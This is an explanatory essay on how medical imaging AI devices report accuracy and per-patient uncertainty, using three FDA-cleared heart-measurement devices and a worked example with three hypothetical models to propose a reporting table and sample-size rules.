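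The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state the systems' accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. They must also describe known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Medical AI counts as high-risk under the Act if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. When adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2027 as the start date for these devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. The Act does not clearly close this gap either, because a system's stated accuracy does not show how uncertain each result is.

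Researchers have their own guidelines for papers. The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) asks for statistical measures of uncertainty, such as confidence intervals. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, asks authors to report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups.

A paper could meet these requests without giving a prediction interval for any individual. The term "calibration" can also cause confusion, because in research on prediction models it usually means that predictions agree with outcomes on average. A paper can therefore report good calibration without having tested any variances.

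### Three devices that measure the heart

FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for many of the devices it allows on the market. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes a program that estimates ejection fraction from ultrasound. Innolitics' *Clarius Ejection Fraction AI* (2026) reproduces the summary for a competing program, which is built into a handheld scanner's app and was cleared by FDA (2026) in March. A third device, EchoMeasure, measures heart volumes, among other things, and FDA (2024) cleared it in October 2024.

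| Device | Test cases | Reference | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 186 | Expert readings | Root mean squared error of 7.2 points |
| Clarius | 279 | Average of human experts | Noninferior with a 10% margin; intraclass correlation 0.78 |
| EchoMeasure (volumes) | 200 | Average of three sonographers | Slopes of 0.91 (contracted) and 0.97 (full) |

A hospital could not rank the devices from these figures, because they do not measure the same thing.

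**Caption** displays the uncertainty of its result, which most of the rules don't go as far as requiring. The sample output in FDA's summary gives an ejection fraction of 59% with a predicted standard error of ±6%, and the category "Normal" with an 80% likelihood that the category is right. The predicted error depends on an image quality score, so it can differ from patient to patient. FDA cleared an earlier version with the same function in January 2022, five months before the guidance on quantitative imaging.

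The sample figures are consistent with a Gaussian calculation. If the normal range starts at 54%, the chance that the true value is at least that high is Φ((59 − 54) ÷ 6), or 80%. The "±6%" is one standard error, so the 95% prediction interval runs from about 47% to 71%. A clinician could easily misread 53% to 65% as the full range of plausible values, but the true value would fall outside that range for about a third of patients.

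The 186 test cases came from three US hospitals. The manufacturer had to show that the root mean squared error was below 9.2 points, and its 95% confidence interval was 6.6 to 7.7. A limit of 9.2 points is lenient near a treatment threshold. If errors are unbiased and Gaussian and the estimate is 42%, the chance that the true value is below 35% is about 17% with a standard deviation of 7.2 points and 22% with one of 9.2.

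The summary reports no statistically significant differences in error between subgroups, including ranges of ejection fraction. But only 33 patients had an ejection fraction below 30%, compared with 73 above 53%. If errors are Gaussian, a test on groups of this size would miss a real difference of 2 points in root mean squared error about half the time.

The summary gives much less evidence for the displayed uncertainty. According to the summary, testing used "equivalence criteria" and evidence that the differences between estimate and reference were normally distributed to verify that the predicted error was successful. It gives no coverage, standardised errors or comparison of predicted with observed error, so a reader can't tell whether patients given ±6 had typical errors of 6 points or 10.

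When uncertainty varies between patients, the errors should look Gaussian only after each is divided by its predicted standard deviation. For example, if half the patients have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 3 points and half with 8, the combined errors include more very small and very large values than a Gaussian would.

Predicting error from image quality should help with blurred videos, but a clear video of an unusual heart could receive a small predicted error even if the estimate is far off. The program also uses the quality score to tell users when no video is good enough for an estimate. The summary does not give the share of patients without a usable video, so readers can't do the worst-case calculation that FDA later recommended.

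The FDA made this program the first of a new device type, measurement software with a plan for future changes that the agency approves in advance. Later devices of that type must meet conditions called special controls. Makers have to test the software with objective measures, include enough patients from important subgroups, and state in the labeling where the software may fail. The conditions don't require a predicted error for each patient, although this program provides one.

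The plan for Caption's own updates is stricter. The manufacturer may retrain the software on more data or add new views of the heart, but the predicted error must pass its test again for each standard view. This is sensible because retraining changes the errors, and the old uncertainties may no longer match them. The plan also limits how often the manufacturer can reuse a test set, making it harder to tune the software to the test.

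The **Clarius** device reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to the 2022 version of Caption's program. Its software picks out the frames, outlines the left ventricle and calculates the ejection fraction, and users can adjust the result by moving markers on the image. The device description in the summary that Innolitics reproduces does not mention a predicted error. A new device can apparently be equivalent to one that displays uncertainty for individual measurements, even if it displays none itself.

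The published results give little indication of how far off a single measurement might be. The software was noninferior to human reviewers with a margin of 10%, and one of the p-values was about 6 × 10⁻²¹. If the test concerned the average difference, a p-value this small would be unremarkable. If individual errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average over 279 exams would be only 0.6 points. An unbiased device would then be nearly 17 standard errors inside a 10-point margin, even though a third of its measurements were more than 10 points off.

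The intraclass correlation of 0.78 isn't enough to determine the measurement standard deviation, because it also depends on how much the patients differ. If the patients' true values had a standard deviation of 13 points, a correlation of 0.78 would imply a measurement standard deviation of about 7 points. If the true values had a standard deviation of 7 points, it would imply less than 4.

**EchoMeasure.** According to Innolitics, the main test used patients from two clinical sites and fitted a straight line to compare the software's measurements with the average of three sonographers' measurements. To pass, the line's slope had to exceed a minimum that the manufacturer had set in advance. Innolitics lists a slope of 0.906 (95% confidence interval 0.795 to 0.993) for the volume of the contracted left ventricle and 0.972 (95% confidence interval 0.893 to 1.054) for the volume of the full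 ventricle.

A slope of 1 doesn't rule out a large bias, since software that added 30 millilitres to every volume would still have that slope. Small departures from 1 can also matter when the two volumes are combined to calculate the ejection fraction. The ventricle described at the start held 120 millilitres when full and 70 after contracting. If the fitted lines passed through zero, the software would on average measure about 117 and 63 millilitres, and the ejection fraction would rise from 42% to 46%.

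The confidence intervals do contain some indirect information about scatter. In ordinary linear regression, the standard error of the slope is

scatter around the line ÷ (standard deviation of the reference volumes × √n).

For the contracted ventricle, the standard error is about 0.05 and n is 200, so the scatter is about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the reference volumes. If those volumes had a standard deviation of 30 millilitres, individual measurements would typically fall about 21 millilitres from the line. This estimate is rough because the manufacturer may have calculated the intervals differently and the scatter may grow with heart size.

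## What should a report of accuracy and variance quality contain?

Hospitals could compare devices like the three above if all reports included the same metrics, but on some popular metrics a useless variance can score as well as a useful one.

Suppose models A, B and C estimate ejection fractions and give identical estimates for every patient. Half the patients have clear scans, with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 2 points. The other half have poor scans, with a standard deviation of 6. There is no bias in either group. The models differ only in the standard deviations they predict:

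- A predicts 4.47 for everyone, which is the square root of the average variance, (4 + 36) ÷ 2 = 20.
- B predicts 2 for clear scans and 6 for poor ones, which is correct.
- C predicts 1 and 3, half the correct values.

With a very large test set, the results would be as follows. (The NLL here includes a constant of 0.92 that the earlier examples left out.)

| Figure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
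| Mean absolute error (points) | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, everyone | 89% | 90% | 59% |
| Coverage, clear scans | almost 100% | 90% | 59% |
| Coverage, poor scans | 78% | 90% | 59% |
| Mean interval width (points) | 14.7 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| ENCE | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Root mean squared error without the most uncertain half | 4.47 | 2 | 2 |
| NLL | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.47 |
| CRPS (points) | 2.42 | 2.26 | 2.44 |

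The mean absolute error does not distinguish the models. Overall coverage reveals the problem with C, but A's coverage is only one percentage point below the target, and the ENCE is zero for both A and B. A's problem is obvious only in the results for the poor scans, where its intervals miss 22% of the patients. Removing the most uncertain half of the patients distinguishes A from B but not B from C, because C ranks the patients correctly.

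The NLL and the CRPS both rank B first, as proper scores should. But A and C have almost the same CRPS despite very different faults, and the NLL ranks C last although C is the easiest to repair. Rescaling would double C's standard deviations and turn it into B, but leave A unchanged, because A's average variance is already right.

Both scores also improve with accuracy. If a fourth model had errors 30% smaller than these models and predicted the same variance for every patient, correct on average, its NLL would be 2.56, better than B's. A hospital might reasonably prefer that model, but it should know that the model cannot identify a poor scan.

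The differences matter near the 35% threshold. For a patient with a poor scan and an estimate of 42%, the chance of a true value below 35% is 12%. A's standard deviation implies a chance of 6%, and C's implies 1%. If the hospital repeats every scan with a predicted standard deviation above 4 points, it will repeat all scans if it uses A, only the poor ones if it uses B, and none if it uses C.

### A joint reporting table

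*Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (Kong, 2026) reports accuracy and uncertainty together. Kong compared five methods that use a lesion's diameters on earlier CT scans to predict how much its volume will change by the next scan. After conformal calibration, the 95% intervals from four of the methods contained the reference value for all 38 test lesions.

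But the intervals were wide, averaging 3.28 on a logarithmic scale for Monte Carlo dropout. In ordinary units, an interval of that width runs from about a fifth of the predicted volume to five times that volume, and an oncologist would learn very little from it. The widths also had almost no correlation with the errors for two of the methods, and a correlation of only 0.22 for dropout.

General checklists cover parts of such a report, but not the variances predicted for individual patients. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask for confidence intervals, tests on outside data and results for demographic subgroups. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* includes items for reporting any recalibration and, if examined, how performance varied between hospitals.

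The next table combines these requests with other published proposals. "Inference" marks a suggestion that goes beyond them.

| What to report | What it shows about A, B and C | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in clinical units, with limits of agreement | No difference | The 2022 FDA guidance |
| Bias and spread in each part of the measurement range, with patient numbers | No difference | FDA for uncertainty across the range; patient numbers are inference |
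| Coverage together with interval width | C's intervals are much too narrow | Kong |
| Observed error at each level of predicted uncertainty | C's standard deviations are half what they should be; A has only one level | Levi and colleagues; Wibbeke and colleagues |
| Coverage and width in subgroups | A misses 22% of patients with poor scans | Kong for parts of the body; grouping by image quality is inference |
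| The same figures at each outside hospital, before and after recalibration | A's coverage falls to 82% where 80% of scans are poor | Tejani and colleagues and *TRIPOD+AI statement* for performance in general; applying this to variances is inference |
| Share of cases deferred, with the errors on deferred and kept cases | With a limit of 4 points, A defers everyone, B the poor scans and C nobody | FDA's 2025 draft for rejected images; errors on deferred cases are inference |
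| NLL or CRPS, compared with a constant variance for the same estimates | B does better than the constant and C does worse | Kong tests such a constant; requiring it is inference |

Comparing against a constant variance takes little work and would reveal many disappointing models. In this example, A is the constant that the others should outperform. A report should also compare the estimates with those from a simple method. In Kong's study, extending a straight line through the earlier measurements gave a typical error of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the best of the five methods. With 38 lesions, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the result gives little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

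Adding up the rows into a single score would be a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of software that detects disease around dental implants, found that studies met 73% of the CLAIM items on average. Yet none had tested its model on outside data, and only one had justified its sample size.

### How many patients does the test need?

If true coverage is 90%, the coverage measured in a test will usually fall within these margins:

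| Test patients | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 60 | ±7.6 points |
| 150 | ±4.8 points |
| 300 | ±3.4 points |
| 600 | ±2.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

A test on 600 patients could not distinguish A's overall coverage of 89% from B's 90%. But if 300 of them had poor scans, A's coverage in that group would be 78%, give or take 4.7 points, which is clearly too low. Dividing the patients into sensible groups can therefore be more informative than doubling the size of the test.

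The groups need to be large enough to estimate coverage, though. One method in Kong's study covered 16 of 17 chest lesions, 13 of 13 abdominal lesions and 7 of 8 others. The 95% confidence interval for the last group runs from 47% to almost 100%, so its coverage could be excellent or very poor. Kong gives the counts and intervals and describes the comparison as exploratory, which is the right way to report a small subgroup.

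The other rows of the table need their own calculations. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, explain how to do this for the point estimate. Their example is a model that predicts pain on a scale from 0 to 100, partly from brain imaging. An earlier test on 53 people had put its R² at 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60. For a more precise test, they calculated these requirements:

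- 184 people for the average bias, to within 2.5 points
- 235 for the variance of the errors
- 258 for the slope between estimates and reference values
- 886 for R², to within 0.05

Riley and colleagues recommend using the largest sample size. That may be too demanding for a measurement device, because R² depends heavily on which patients are in the test. They would still include R², partly because it affects the precision of the bias and slope. A maker that cares mostly about bias and coverage could justify a smaller study.

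The same approach works for the three models. Their errors have an overall variance of 20, so measuring the bias to within half a point requires

20 × (1.96 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 307 patients.

To check a predicted standard deviation to within 10% when errors are Gaussian, one needs about

½ × (1.96 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 192 patients

at each level of predicted uncertainty. Five levels would require 960 patients. This is close to the upper end of the 500–1,000 cases that Wibbeke and colleagues recommend. With their 100 cases per bin, which they call "just an educated guess", the margin is about 14%.

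Riley and colleagues object to rules of thumb because the right number of patients depends on the model and the purpose. C's twofold error would be obvious with 20 patients at each level, but detecting a 5% error would require nearly 800. Both numbers would be higher if large errors were more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

### Different patients for training, calibration and testing

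The developer should divide the patients into at least three sets: one to train the network, one to determine the scaling factor or interval width, and one to test the finished system. Choosing between designs or deciding when to stop training requires additional held-out cases, which may come from the training patients but not from the test set.

If a developer rescales C's variances on the test patients and then reports calibration on those same patients, the mean squared standardised error will be exactly 1, because the scaling factor is calculated to make it 1. Conformal intervals have the same problem. If the developer chooses the width that contains 90% of the test errors, coverage in the test will be 90%, even if it is different in later patients.

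The data have to be split into training and test sets by patient, as Tejani and colleagues generally advise. If one frame of an echocardiogram is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the network is tested on an image nearly identical to one it was trained on, and both the error and the variance will look better than they are. Tejani and colleagues also discourage the term "validation", which some researchers use for tuning a model and others for testing it.

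Kong divided 129 patients into 84 for development, 19 for calibration and 26 for testing. This avoided leakage but left very few patients for calibration. With 19 patients, a 95% conformal interval has to use the largest calibration score, so one unusual patient can widen everyone's intervals. The dropout intervals were almost 1.8 times as wide as Gaussian errors of the observed size would require.

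Some patients had several lesions, so Kong used only the largest score from each calibration patient. In the test, one method's intervals covered 36 of 38 lesions (95%), but covered every lesion in only 24 of 26 patients (92%). A report should therefore specify whether coverage is per lesion or per patient.

Researchers should also train the model several times from different random starting weights, because a good variance may be partly luck. Kong trained the neural networks ten times and tested each version on the same 38 lesions. The ten runs show how much the results depend on training, but the sample is still 38 lesions. If a developer counted ten runs on 600 patients as 6,000 patients, the margin for coverage would appear to shrink from ±2.4 points to ±0.8.

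Training a model several times helps to judge the method, but a hospital uses only one of the trained models. The report should give that model's test results in separate rows. The developer should choose the model before seeing any test results, because picking the best of ten runs by their test results tunes the model to the test.

### Limits set before the test

The developer should decide before the test how good the results must be, because a table of results alone doesn't settle that. FDA gives the example of an MRI tool that must keep its bias below 10% for lesions from 3 to 20 millimetres across. This is a useful example to follow because it specifies the measure, the limit and the range of lesion sizes.

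*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models for chronic kidney disease, extends the idea to uncertainty. It set eight criteria before the analysis, including at least 90% coverage on data from another source and a change in coverage of no more than 5 percentage points. A model gets two points for meeting a criterion and one for coming within 20% of the threshold.

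Fixing the criteria in advance is sensible, but the scoring is too generous. If "within 20%" means within a fifth of the 90% threshold, coverage of 72% would still earn a point. The threshold itself is too strict, because a model with a true coverage of 90% would fail it by chance about half the time.

A better rule would account for the number of patients tested. For example, a maker could promise that the whole 95% confidence interval for coverage will lie above 85%. With 600 patients, at least 526 reference values would have to fall inside their prediction intervals. B would pass about 98% of the time and C practically never. But A would also pass nearly 90% of the time, so the maker needs a separate limit for poor scans. With 300 poor scans, the same rule requires at least 266 successes. B would pass about 81% of the time and A almost never.

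With only 60 poor scans, the rule would require 56 successes, and even B would pass just 27% of the time. With the limit lowered to 80%, B would pass about 75% of the time and A would still fail about 96% of the time. A maker can work this out before collecting data, and then either recruit more patients or accept a looser limit.

The limits should also cover usefulness, since very wide intervals can meet any coverage target. For ejection fraction, the maker might set a maximum average width and a maximum share of deferred patients. Cardiologists should help choose these numbers, because statistics cannot determine when an interval is too wide to help with a decision.

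### Is this too much to ask?

The people who buy, approve or maintain the software should study all eight rows of the table. Clinicians may not have time to read them and don't need to. The cardiologist should see the estimate and its interval, and a short note could add how often such intervals contained the expert reading for scans of similar quality.

The calculations also take little work. A developer can calculate nearly everything in the table from a spreadsheet with one row per patient, containing the estimate, reference value, predicted standard deviation, hospital, relevant groups and whether the software deferred the case. If patient privacy permits, publishing this spreadsheet would be better than publishing the table, because others could calculate the measures the developer left out.

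Estimating the variance need not take much computation. The tutorial by Gheiji and colleagues includes working code for dropout, ensembles and conformal prediction that runs on a free online service. To make this possible, the code sometimes trains only the last layer of the network, so a full clinical system would need more computation.

The reference readings take the most work. If three experts each spent ten minutes on each of 600 echocardiograms, the readings would take 300 hours. But a proper test of accuracy needs reference readings anyway, and using them to test the variance too adds almost no work. More work is needed to include calibration patients and to make the subgroups large enough.

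For rare diseases, 600 patients may not exist. It would be unreasonable to keep every model for these diseases out of use, but developers should publish the small numbers with their confidence intervals and avoid claims about groups the test could not assess.

A more serious objection is that researchers already neglect shorter requests. *Quality of reporting of studies on artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that fewer than half of studies reported 11 of the CLAIM items, and lists measures of significance and uncertainty among the worrying gaps. Researchers would probably neglect another voluntary checklist too, unless journals, regulators or hospitals insisted on it.

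They could start by requiring only the typical error, coverage and average interval width, each given separately for clear and poor scans. In the example, those figures are enough to tell A, B and C apart.
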